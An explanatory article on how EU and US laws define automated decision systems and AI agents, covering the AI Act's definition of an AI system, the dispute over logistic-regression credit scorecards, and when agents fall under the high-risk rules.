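# Automated Decision Systems and AI Agents: Where Regulators Draw the Line

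## Decision systems, agents and the work a legal definition does

An automated decision system is software whose output makes or helps make a decision about a person or case. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices have long used such systems to rate borrowers, sort job applications or calculate benefits. An AI agent, a more recent product, is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through tools, accounts or other software. Legislators in Europe and the United States wrote most of their rules on automation with decision systems in mind. Whether those rules also cover agents depends largely on how each law defines what it regulates.

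### Two overlapping kinds of system

A decision system takes in data about a person, such as an income, a school record or a list of arrests. The software applies a formula or a statistical model and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. An official may then read the output and make a decision, or the software may carry out the decision unaided. The Brooklyn Eagle (2019) reported that social workers in New York used such systems to evaluate the risk of child abuse, and that courts there computed risk scores that were used in decisions on sentencing, parole and probation.

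The software can be as simple as a spreadsheet. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, the legal scholar Rashida Richardson (2022) describes an Idaho case in which an Excel formula cut Medicaid benefits (public health coverage for people on low incomes) by 20 or 30 percent. The cuts affected 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some of the people who sued had become more ill as a result, and the court found the cuts unconstitutional.

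An agent works in a loop. In most current products, it is built around a large language model, the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from France's data protection authority, describes how the user makes a request and the model draws up a plan, then carries it out with the tools it has, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Each "tool call" is a request that the model writes in the format the other software expects, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. An agent rebooking a cancelled flight might search for seats, find that the cheapest one lands too late, search again, pay for a different one and write to the hotel, all without making a judgment about any person.

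That difference affects how harm comes about. A chatbot often does harm when a user acts on what it has produced, whereas an agent can do harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, point out in their survey of 30 widely used products. A score on a recruiter's screen is like the chatbot's answer in this respect, since nothing happens until the recruiter does something with it. (Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, with no suggestion that the software has intentions, and the words are best read that way throughout the subject.)

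One product can easily be both an automated decision system and an AI agent, because the first term describes what an output is for and the second describes how software operates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recruitment agent that screens CVs against the requirements of a job, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar and drafts the rejection emails. It works as a classic decision system when it ranks candidates and as an agent when it schedules interviews and drafts emails. Other products fit only one category. Idaho's spreadsheet was a decision system but not an agent, and an agent that tests and repairs computer code may never play a part in a decision about a person. The boundaries of the term "AI agent" remain unsettled, and the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* offers one of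 several competing definitions.

### Five example systems

Five systems, all invented, make it possible to compare one law with another.

- The scoring tool reads job applications and gives each applicant a number from 0 to 100. A recruiter looks at the numbers and chooses whom to interview.
- The hiring agent finds possible candidates online, contacts them, puts questions to them and books interviews with some of them. It issues no score at any point.
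- The purchasing agent negotiates prices and delivery terms with supplier companies. It then buys what its owner needs, within a budget that the owner has set.
- The operations agent has administrator access to a company's cloud, the rented computers on which the company's software and data sit. It can restart services, change settings and delete files without waiting for an engineer.
- The trading agent reads the news as it comes out and works out what it might mean for the price of a share. It sends buy and sell orders to the market on that basis.

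These examples are all plausible. Nannini and colleagues include recruitment, software operations and finance in their list of common agent types, and Darous mentions autonomous financial agents among current applications. The scoring tool and the hiring agent both affect who gets a job, though in quite different ways. The other three act on companies, machines and markets, and affect people indirectly.

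### How a statutory definition works

A statutory definition determines who has legal duties as well as what a term means, and it usually does so in stages. It starts with a broad term such as "AI system", then excludes listed technologies. A trigger, commonly a type of use, then identifies the systems that worried lawmakers. Duties apply only to those systems, and might be to disclose that the system exists, have it audited or explain its results.

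The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, has all these parts. Its threshold term is automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, which includes technology that merely assists a decision about an individual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exclusions include calculators, databases and anti-virus software. The trigger is a second, narrower term, "covered ADMT", which means ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about work, housing, credit or health care. The law's substantive duties apply only to covered ADMT. A program that puts applicants' files into alphabetical order for a hiring manager arguably assists a decision about individuals, but the use is clerical, so the law places no duties on the employer for it.

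The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar structure. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the definition of "AI system" as key to the Act's scope, because the rules for AI systems apply only to systems that meet it. The Act bans some practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency in a limited number of cases, but the great majority of systems that meet the definition fall into none of these groups and face no requirements.

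An AI agent may easily meet a law's threshold term without creating any duties for its owner, so "does the law cover AI agents?" is a poor question to put to a lawyer. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven legal and policy frameworks, argues that a framework which mischaracterises its subject will attach duties to the wrong features of the technology. That seems right, but a statute could describe agents perfectly and still impose duties on almost none of their owners, because the trigger for those duties was written for credit scores.

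### New York's task force and the spreadsheet problem

Automated decision systems gave lawmakers trouble well before AI agents were on sale. *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute, records that New York City was the first US jurisdiction to set up a task force on government use of these systems. The city's Local Law 49 of 2018 defined them as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions", and expressly included machine learning and other data processing. The mayor appointed the task force's members in May 2018. A year later, according to the Brooklyn Eagle, they were still not sure how to define the systems they were supposed to study.

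The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) describes the problems with a broad legal definition. Read literally, the definition might cover a city employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula, or someone who searches the internet. It would also cover a predictive model built with machine learning, and it gave no way to distinguish that model from the spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad because they feared excluding tools that would later turn out to matter. Others thought the breadth would draw attention away from the systems the law was meant for and make any recommendation unworkable. The members discussed alternatives for months and agreed on none.

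New York's law had a threshold term but left the trigger to the task force, which was to recommend criteria for deciding which systems should face further procedures. The members made some progress on this, proposing that a central city body write guidelines for ranking systems by priority. The ranking would depend on whether a tool helps to make a decision or only explores data, whether it uses personal information, how easily someone can explain it, and how large and lasting its effects might be. Agencies would start with the highest-priority systems and work down. A diagram in the task force's report places automated decision systems within the larger set of computer systems and draws the boundary as a dotted line to show that its location is uncertain.

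Ranking is a sensible way to allocate a limited budget but a much weaker legal test, because an agency needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it has a duty. Task force members also disagreed over whether they could examine systems the city was using, and in the end they reviewed only four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

Not everyone agreed that the definition's breadth had been an obstacle. *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, an article from the public-records news site MuckRock, quotes a member from outside government who said that whether a tool counts should depend on the context and purpose of its use, so spreadsheets could qualify. The Idaho case strongly supports this view, because a definition that excluded all spreadsheets would have excluded the one that cut 3,600 people's benefits.

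The task force also had a less noticed difficulty in defining a decision. Its report said that it was "not always clear what constitutes a 'decision'", and that an agency's action might have a whole sequence of decisions behind it. This ambiguity is a minor problem for a benefits formula, but it is most of the problem for an agent that takes fifty small steps towards a goal.

Richardson, a co-author of the shadow report, later tried to write the definition that the city had failed to agree on. She thinks one definition cannot serve two purposes, so she offers two, the narrower nested inside the wider. The comprehensive definition is for inventories, commissions and official studies that find out what systems exist. It covers any tool, method or formula that uses computation to automate, aid or replace government decisions, judgments or policy implementation, and it lists 25 functions, from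 predicting and scoring to merging and calculating. The narrow definition is for laws that impose bans, limits or burdens, such as required audits. It cuts the functions to five (predicting, classifying, optimizing, identifying and recommending) and requires an effect on people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety.

Both versions avoid naming techniques. She argues that a statute that names "linear regression" or "neural networks" relies on judges, officials and the public knowing what those are, and ties the law to the methods in use when it was written. She compares the American cloning bills of the late 1990s, many of which described particular laboratory procedures then available, with Canada's broader wording, which could cover methods not yet developed.

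Her exemptions depend heavily on how a system affects people. An email spam filter computes and classifies, so it fits most of the technical side of her definition, but she would exempt it because no agency uses it to help with decisions about the public and the harm from a wrongly blocked message is conjectural. She declines to exempt accounting software across the board because some packages include modules that inform layoffs, work schedules, contracts and budget cuts. Someone has to examine how an agency uses the package before exempting it. This makes the outcome less certain, since two agencies with the same software may get different answers, and neither can tell from the type of product alone whether it is exempt. Her definitions also depend on identifying a decision, a judgment or an act of policy, so they run into the same difficulty with sequences that the task force did.

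### Where definitions differ

Laws on automation part company on half a dozen questions, and a system can pass from covered to uncovered on any one of them.

Technique is the most visible part of a definition. Colorado's earlier law, SB 205, applied to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output. The 2026 law drops that condition, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) concludes that a program that merely checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would now count as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). There is a good argument for the change, since a simpler system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate. EPIC's *What's in a Name?*, a survey of definitions by an American privacy group, stresses this point. The argument against the change, illustrated by New York's spreadsheet example, is that without some test of technique, the other parts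 of the definition have to exclude ordinary office software.

Agents have different degrees of independence, and legislators must decide whether to set a threshold in law. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer as the agent becomes more independent. An owner can move the same agent along this scale by changing a setting, which makes independence awkward to write into a statute.

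Definitions also differ in the kind of output they cover. Some require a score, a classification or a recommendation that software gives to a person. Sending an email, deleting a file or placing an order is a different kind of output, and wording that suits the scoring tool may not describe what the hiring agent does. A related difference is how much the output must count in the decision. One law may apply only where the machine decides alone, another where its output counts for more than anything else, and a third, like Colorado's, wherever the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. All three tests presuppose a decision in which the output can be given some weight.

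Field of use often matters more than anything about the software. Nannini and colleagues hold that an agent's legal position depends on the domain it operates in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal architecture, which most agents share. The same model could run both the hiring agent and the purchasing agent, but a law confined to employment would cover only the hiring agent.

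Some laws exempt systems whose outputs a person must approve before they take effect, while under others that approval makes no difference. The exemption makes sense if the person really judges the case, but research gives some reason to doubt that this happens. Richardson describes "automation bias", the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite evidence that the system is faulty. It arises when the task is complex or the stakes are high, or when the official is inexperienced, overworked or too confident in the software. She also reports that people who have seen a system make mistakes tend to start ignoring or overriding it. With an agent, a person may approve a single email, the initial plan or a batch of actions the agent has lined up, and a statute that refers only to "human review" does not settle which of these is enough.

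## Inference and autonomy: what the EU AI Act counts as an AI system

The EU AI Act defines an AI system mainly by how software arrives at its outputs, and only slightly by what the software does with them. The definition is in Article 3(1), and recital 12, in the Act's preamble, helps explain it. The European Commission published guidelines on both in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

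### Seven elements, most of them easy to meet

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) is designed to work "with varying levels of autonomy" and (3) may adapt after deployment. It (4) has explicit or implicit objectives and (5) infers from its input how to generate (6) outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which (7) can influence physical or virtual environments.

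Four of the definition's elements exclude almost nothing. "Machine-based" covers all hardware and software, and in the Commission's view even biological systems that can compute. Objectives may be goals that a developer has coded or goals that an observer could deduce from the system's behaviour, so nearly every program has some. The list of outputs begins with "such as", which leaves it open. A system need only be able to influence an environment, and virtual environments include flows of data. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, September 2026) points out that spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers may meet all four while running entirely on rules that people wrote.

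Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. Under Article 3(1), a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so the Commission treats it as optional, and a model frozen before release can still be an AI system.

The Commission also distinguishes between the phase when a system is built and the phase when it is used, and an element of the definition may be present in only one of them. Much of the argument about credit scoring depends on this distinction.

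### How little autonomy is enough

Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes this to exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. Software has enough independence if it produces an output that nobody has specified exactly, even when a person types in the data. It does not have to act on the output, so a program that only makes recommendations also meets the autonomy requirement.

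Villalobos-Quesada doubts that any program would fail such a test, because all programs carry out some operations automatically. She also finds it unclear whether the test applies to the system as a whole or to each operation, such as collecting data, calculating and producing a result. The Commission adds at one point that the degree of independence must be "reasonable", but it doesn't set a minimum or give an example of a program that would fall below it.

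The scoring tool, which leaves every decision to a recruiter, and the operations agent, which can delete a company's files without anyone's approval, both meet this low threshold. Article 3(1) does not distinguish between an agent that acts alone and one whose owner approves each step. The Commission considers the level of autonomy important when a provider designs human oversight, but that comes after the system has qualified as AI.

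### Why "infers" carries most of the weight

Because the other elements are so easy to meet, it is mainly inference that distinguishes AI from ordinary software. The Commission calls it a "key, indispensable condition".

Recital 12 gives "infer" two meanings. The first is the process of obtaining outputs from inputs, which happens mostly when the system is in use. The second is a capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which applies mostly when the system is being built. The Commission emphasizes the building phase, because Article 3(1) refers to a system that infers *how to* generate outputs. Its example is an email spam filter. Developers give a training procedure many messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the procedure finds patterns that separate the two groups, without anyone writing the resulting rule. Once in use, the filter applies those patterns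 to new messages.

Machine learning of this kind is one of two families of technique that qualify under recital 12. The other is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which need not learn from data. In early expert systems for medical diagnosis, for example, developers encoded what doctors knew as facts and rules, and the software selected and combined the rules needed to draw a conclusion from a particular patient's symptoms.

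Recital 12 also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) finds unresolved ambiguities in the fine distinction between combining human rules and executing them, and considers the criterion of inference vague when applied to real examples. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) draws the boundary differently from the Commission. It puts classical expert systems in health insurance outside the definition, on the ground that predefined rules always give the same results. The same could be said of many diagnostic expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI.

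### What the Commission leaves out

According to recital 12, inference has to go beyond "basic data processing". The Commission describes four groups of systems that do not meet this requirement.

| Excluded group | Examples from the guidelines | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's buyers of a product; an ordinary spreadsheet; a sales dashboard | The software follows fixed human instructions or only describes data |
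| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax | The software applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |
| Established optimisation methods | Linear and logistic regression (on one reading); machine learning that speeds up weather simulations | The system has some capacity to infer but does not go beyond basic data processing |

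The first group raises few problems, and it would have resolved the New York task force's concern about a city employee using a spreadsheet formula. *AI know it when AI see it*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, finds at least some assurance in the guidelines that the Commission does not intend to cover many traditional kinds of computing.

The chess program is harder to classify. A minimax program looks ahead through possible moves, assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and picks the move with the best worst-case score. The Commission excludes it because it can do this without learning from data. But expert systems don't have to learn from data either, and the Commission's list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques includes "search and optimisation methods", which would ordinarily cover minimax. A company whose software plans delivery routes by searching through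 possible routes could find support in the guidelines for either classification.

Learning from data does not always make a system AI. The Commission excludes, for example, a satellite network in which machine learning models predict traffic and help to allocate power and bandwidth. It explains that the learning improves computational performance and does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* objects that it remains unclear when a system crosses from basic computation into AI, and the satellite example seems to support this.

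### When a recommendation becomes a decision

The Commission explains each of the four kinds of output in the definition. A recommendation suggests an action, a product or a possible decision, and the Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for people to evaluate. It adds that if a system's recommendations are "automatically applied, they become decisions".

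Suppose the employer changes a setting so that the scoring tool automatically invites every applicant with more than 70 points to interview. The model and scores stay the same, but the output is now a decision rather than a recommendation because no recruiter reviews the score before the invitation goes out. The change makes no difference under Article 3(1), which lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs, but it can matter a good deal under data protection law.

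Agents often apply their own recommendations. When the operations agent restarts a server, it selects the action and carries it out without a person in between. That fits the Commission's account of a decision as a conclusion or choice that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings "without any human intervention". An agent that makes fifty tool calls could therefore make fifty decisions, most of them trivial. This definition is much broader than the one that troubled New York's task force. The Commission can define decisions this broadly because classifying an output as a decision does not by itself trigger any duty under the Act.

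### An office bot, an assistant and an agent

Many companies use scripted office bots, which operate other programs in place of a clerk. Each night, a hypothetical bot opens the day's order forms, copies the figures into the accounts, updates customers' records and sends invoices. If an invoice is 30 days overdue, the bot suspends the customer's account and sends a letter. Its developers wrote every step and condition.

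The bot almost certainly has enough autonomy. The Commission considers an expert system sufficiently independent when people have delegated a process to it and it produces an output on its own. But the bot does not meet the inference requirement, because it follows fixed rules written by people and no learning, reasoning or modelling took place at any stage. The Act's rules for AI systems therefore do not apply to it, even though it can cut off a customer when nobody is in the office.

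If the developers gave the bot a trained model to read handwritten forms, it would probably count as an AI system, even though it would have no more power over customers than before. The Commission's description of basic data processing excludes systems that use AI techniques, so the bot would no longer fit it.

The Commission mentions a much milder product, a corporate virtual assistant whose objective is to answer users' questions about a set of documents accurately. If it runs on a language model, it easily meets the definition, even though it only displays text for an employee to read.

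A language-model agent meets the definition for the same reason. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence, and the Commission lists this among its examples of machine learning. The agent's planning and tool calls add autonomy and influence, but the assistant already had enough of both. The 2025 guidelines have no passage on AI agents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do mention "agentic AI systems", and treat them as AI systems whose linked components may need assessment as a single whole. (The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose AI model inside the agent.)

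The hiring, purchasing, operations and trading agents are therefore all AI systems if they run on language models. Training the scoring tool with most forms of machine learning would make it an AI system too. The definition separates AI from other software, but it doesn't separate agents from modern decision tools. It also doesn't measure independence, because the office bot falls outside it despite doing more without supervision than the document assistant, which falls within it.

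### The dispute over credit scorecards

A credit scorecard assigns weights to facts such as income, debts and payment history, and adds them up. Many lenders set the weights by logistic regression. They take the records of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match what happened. The formula then turns a new applicant's total, *z*, into a probability of default:

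*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the procedure produces *z* = −3 + 0.8 × (number of missed payments). An applicant with no missed payments has a *z* of −3 and a probability of default of about 5 percent. With two missed payments, *z* rises to −1.4 and the probability to about 20 percent. Anyone can check the result with a pocket calculator, but the procedure derived the figure of 0.8 from the data, and nobody at the bank chose it.

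Regression seems to involve inference in the sense of recital 12, but the Commission may have excluded it from the definition of an AI system in a badly written passage. The passage excludes systems that "improve mathematical optimisation" or that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant systems that speed up the calculation of a regression, not regression itself. The examples that follow, about weather simulations and satellites, support her reading. The finance industry reads the passage as excluding regression outright. This reading also has some support because, according to the next sentence, "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

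Even on the industry's reading, the explanation is hard to accept. Four paragraphs later, the Commission limits basic data processing to systems with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of their lifecycle, and fitting weights to past borrowers' records is surely modelling.

The dispute matters because the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and a scorecard that is not an AI system cannot be on it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a legal blog, predicted that an exclusion could be "hugely impactful", since regression is common in consumer credit scoring and in underwriting for life and health insurance. It also warned that courts and market surveillance authorities might not follow the guidelines. The duties for systems on the list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August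 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Industry groups began arguing for a narrow definition before the Act was final. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cited the European Central Bank's view that creditworthiness models are not risky if they rely only on simple techniques, such as regression, under human supervision. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the Commission's guidelines almost at once, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the definition.

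By April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee, writing for around 2,500 financial and insurance companies, was worried that the EU's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. It reported "indications" that the office might be reconsidering, but did not say what they were. The committee asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone regression models are not AI.

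The committee argues that such models are transparent because each variable's weight shows its effect and the same application always gets the same score. Banks already have to validate the models independently, test them against past results and keep an audit trail, so the committee says a second set of duties would cost money without reducing risk. It concedes that regression can be part of an AI system when it is the last step in a larger process, for example when other methods generate the variables from data and the bank regularly retrains the models.

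These are respectable reasons for regulating scorecards lightly, but they are much weaker as an interpretation of Article 3(1), which does not mention opacity and makes adaptiveness optional. A fully transparent model can still have derived its weights from data. Villalobos-Quesada observes that risk, transparency and explainability play no part in the current definition, and suggests research into whether they should.

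Villalobos-Quesada also applied the definition to SPIDeRR, a logistic regression system, not yet in use, that estimates a person's probability of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online symptom questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables and a fitting procedure calculated the weights. She turned the seven elements into questions and answered them for SPIDeRR. The four easy elements were clearly present and adaptiveness was clearly absent. Autonomy and inference were present to some degree while the researchers were building the model, but very limited or absent in use, when SPIDeRR only puts a user's answers into a fixed formula.

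The result for SPIDeRR was inconclusive. The Act regulates products that companies put on the market, which is arguably a reason to give the use phase more weight, but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that an element may be present in only one phase. SPIDeRR also did not clearly match any of the Commission's excluded examples. If a legal scholar with full access to the design cannot classify a formula that a person could work out by hand, a small lender is unlikely to do better.

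### Exclusion by performance and by age

Two of the Commission's criteria have little to do with inference. The first, performance, excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically relies on machine learning. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the threshold is undefined. Read literally, the criterion would also exclude an elaborate model that predicts no better than an average. Poor performance would then exempt the model's provider from the Act, which the Commission can hardly have intended.

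Under the second criterion, the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. This sign is not reliable, because trained spam filters have also been used for many years and the Commission presents one as a standard example of AI. Long use may show that people understand a method, but it does not show that the method is harmless. Old credit scoring methods, for example, have affected a great many people.

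Meinel and colleagues, like EPIC, object that simple software can still do serious harm. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that assesses the risk that an offender will commit another crime. They warn that excluding such tools could encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a company designs its product to stay just outside the law's scope. A lender might use machine learning to find the best weights, copy them into a table of points and present the table as a set of rules. A regulator could respond that people did not "solely" define the rules, as recital 12 requires for the exclusion, but would need to know where the table came from. Meinel and colleagues would prefer a test of "limited controllability" to one of technical complexity.

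### Case by case, with no ruling yet

For borderline cases, the Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is possible. Each system has to be assessed on its own architecture and functions. The exclusions are therefore only a guide, and a bank cannot assume that its system is excluded just because it is described as regression.

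This flexibility is useful against a lender with a disguised points table, but less so to an honest provider who wants to know whether the Act applies. In its commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the law firm Reed Smith regrets the lack of a practical approach that would let organisations evaluate their position with legal certainty. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen overly cautious interpretations, and that a Dutch non-governmental organisation advises others to "err on the side of caution". She also fears that authorities in different member states will classify the same system differently.

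The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the definition yet. The first questions about the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court in November 2024, in a dispute between a mobile phone company and a customer over automatically generated bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the 17 questions. They concern explanations, access to source code and consumer contracts, and none concerns the meaning of "AI system". In several of them, the Sofia court assumes that the Act applies to automated billing, although software that calculates a bill by fixed rules looks very much like basic data processing. The Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because it did not contain enough information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL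 BULGARIA II*, 2026).

A third Bulgarian case was still pending in August 2026. It arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to simulate a road accident from data the expert entered, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asked whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system when a judgment relies on the expert's report. Only an AI system can be high-risk, so the Court of Justice might have to consider Article 3(1) first. But it could avoid that question by finding that the software is not on the high-risk list. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points out that the relevant entry covers systems for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and an expert witness is not one.

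## Intended purpose: when the EU treats an agent as high-risk

Once software counts as an AI system, its provider's duties depend mainly on the use the provider intends for it. Article 6 of the AI Act identifies high-risk systems largely on that basis. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, inform users, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 6 in May 2026. Like its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they are not binding.

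### Products and listed uses

An AI system can be high-risk because of its connection to a regulated product or because of its use. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product.

The use route, in Article 6(2), matters far more for agents. It refers to Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list is exhaustive, so a use that only resembles a listed one does not count. The Commission can add uses, but only under conditions set by the Act.

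Most entries in Annex III describe purposes, not scores or other outputs, so they can cover agents too. One entry covers "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". This includes the scoring tool. It also includes the hiring agent, because finding people, questioning them and choosing whom to interview is recruitment even if no one sees a score.

The list has no entry for ordinary buying, so it does not cover the purchasing agent. The nearest entry covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons. The European Commission therefore excludes software that assesses companies from their balance sheets. It also excludes software that gives a credit score to the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A purchasing agent could therefore check whether a supplier was close to bankruptcy without becoming high-risk. The list does not include share trading either, so the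 trading agent is also outside it.

The operations agent is harder to classify. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and in July 2026 EU legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, software has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation. This seems to exclude the operations agent, even in a critical data centre. But the new definition still covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. An agent that can delete a hospital network's files might well meet that condition, even if its provider intended it only for automation.

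A system can be high-risk even if a person signs off on its output. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so the scoring tool stays high-risk even though a recruiter makes every decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. It can also bear on the classification indirectly, because a provider may cite it when arguing that the software only prepares material for a person to judge.

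### Four exemptions, and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions, on the theory that such a system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The Commission's examples show that an exempt task has to be modest.

| Condition | A task that could qualify | A task that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
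| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

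In most of these examples, software can sort, convert or fetch material and remain exempt, but it loses the exemption once it judges the merits of a case or the value of the evidence. The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it does not require a separate risk assessment, so a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains.

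A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from an employer's past recruitment decisions. The tool is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though it does not profile the applicants.

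The hiring agent is unlikely to be exempt under these rules. It reads people's profiles, questions them and picks some for interview, which it can hardly do without evaluating them. An agent with a much simpler task might be exempt, such as one that finds a free hour in two calendars after a recruiter has chosen the candidate.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Before putting a system on the market, a provider must record which condition for exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation simplified the registration but still requires it. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

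### Agents made of several parts

Developers often assemble agents from several models and tools. The European Commission would treat these parts as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Splitting the hiring agent into separate programs for searching profiles, writing messages, recording answers and booking interviews would therefore not by itself exempt it, even if each program looked procedural.

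The draft is less clear about harmless parts. One paragraph keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the examination of a case. Another denies it to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that qualification. Read literally, the second paragraph would remove the calendar tool's exemption just because an agent had used it. The Commission probably means something narrower, since it refers to its earlier discussion. The final guidelines should clarify this, because most agents depend on such tools.

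### An agent sold for any task

Many agents have no particular purpose. Their providers advertise assistants that can use a customer's email, files and browser to do whatever the customer asks. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. On a literal reading, hiring is not part of an agent's intended purpose if the provider never mentions it.

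The European Commission takes almost the opposite view. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. It considers this especially likely when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, an agent that can read CVs and send emails could foreseeably be used to screen job applicants. On this view, the provider of an agent offered for any task has the duties that apply to high-risk systems unless it takes steps to avoid them.

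A provider can't keep an agent out of the high-risk category just by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service. If the terms forbid recruitment but the provider's website shows the agent shortlisting candidates for a warehouse job, the Commission would disregard the ban because the example promotes the forbidden use. The provider has a much better case if its manual, contracts, advertising and documentation all describe the same limits clearly and concretely. The draft does not require the provider to block the forbidden uses by technical means.

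A weakness of the Commission's interpretation is that it uses foreseeability as a reason to widen the intended purpose. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the Commission acknowledges in its draft that such misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition. A provider could therefore argue that a use it foresaw but never advertised is misuse at most. This argument seems weak if the provider promised that the agent could do any task, because giving it one more task is not misuse. It seems stronger if the provider was only vague about what the agent is for.

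### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The European Commission notes that the last case includes general-purpose systems.

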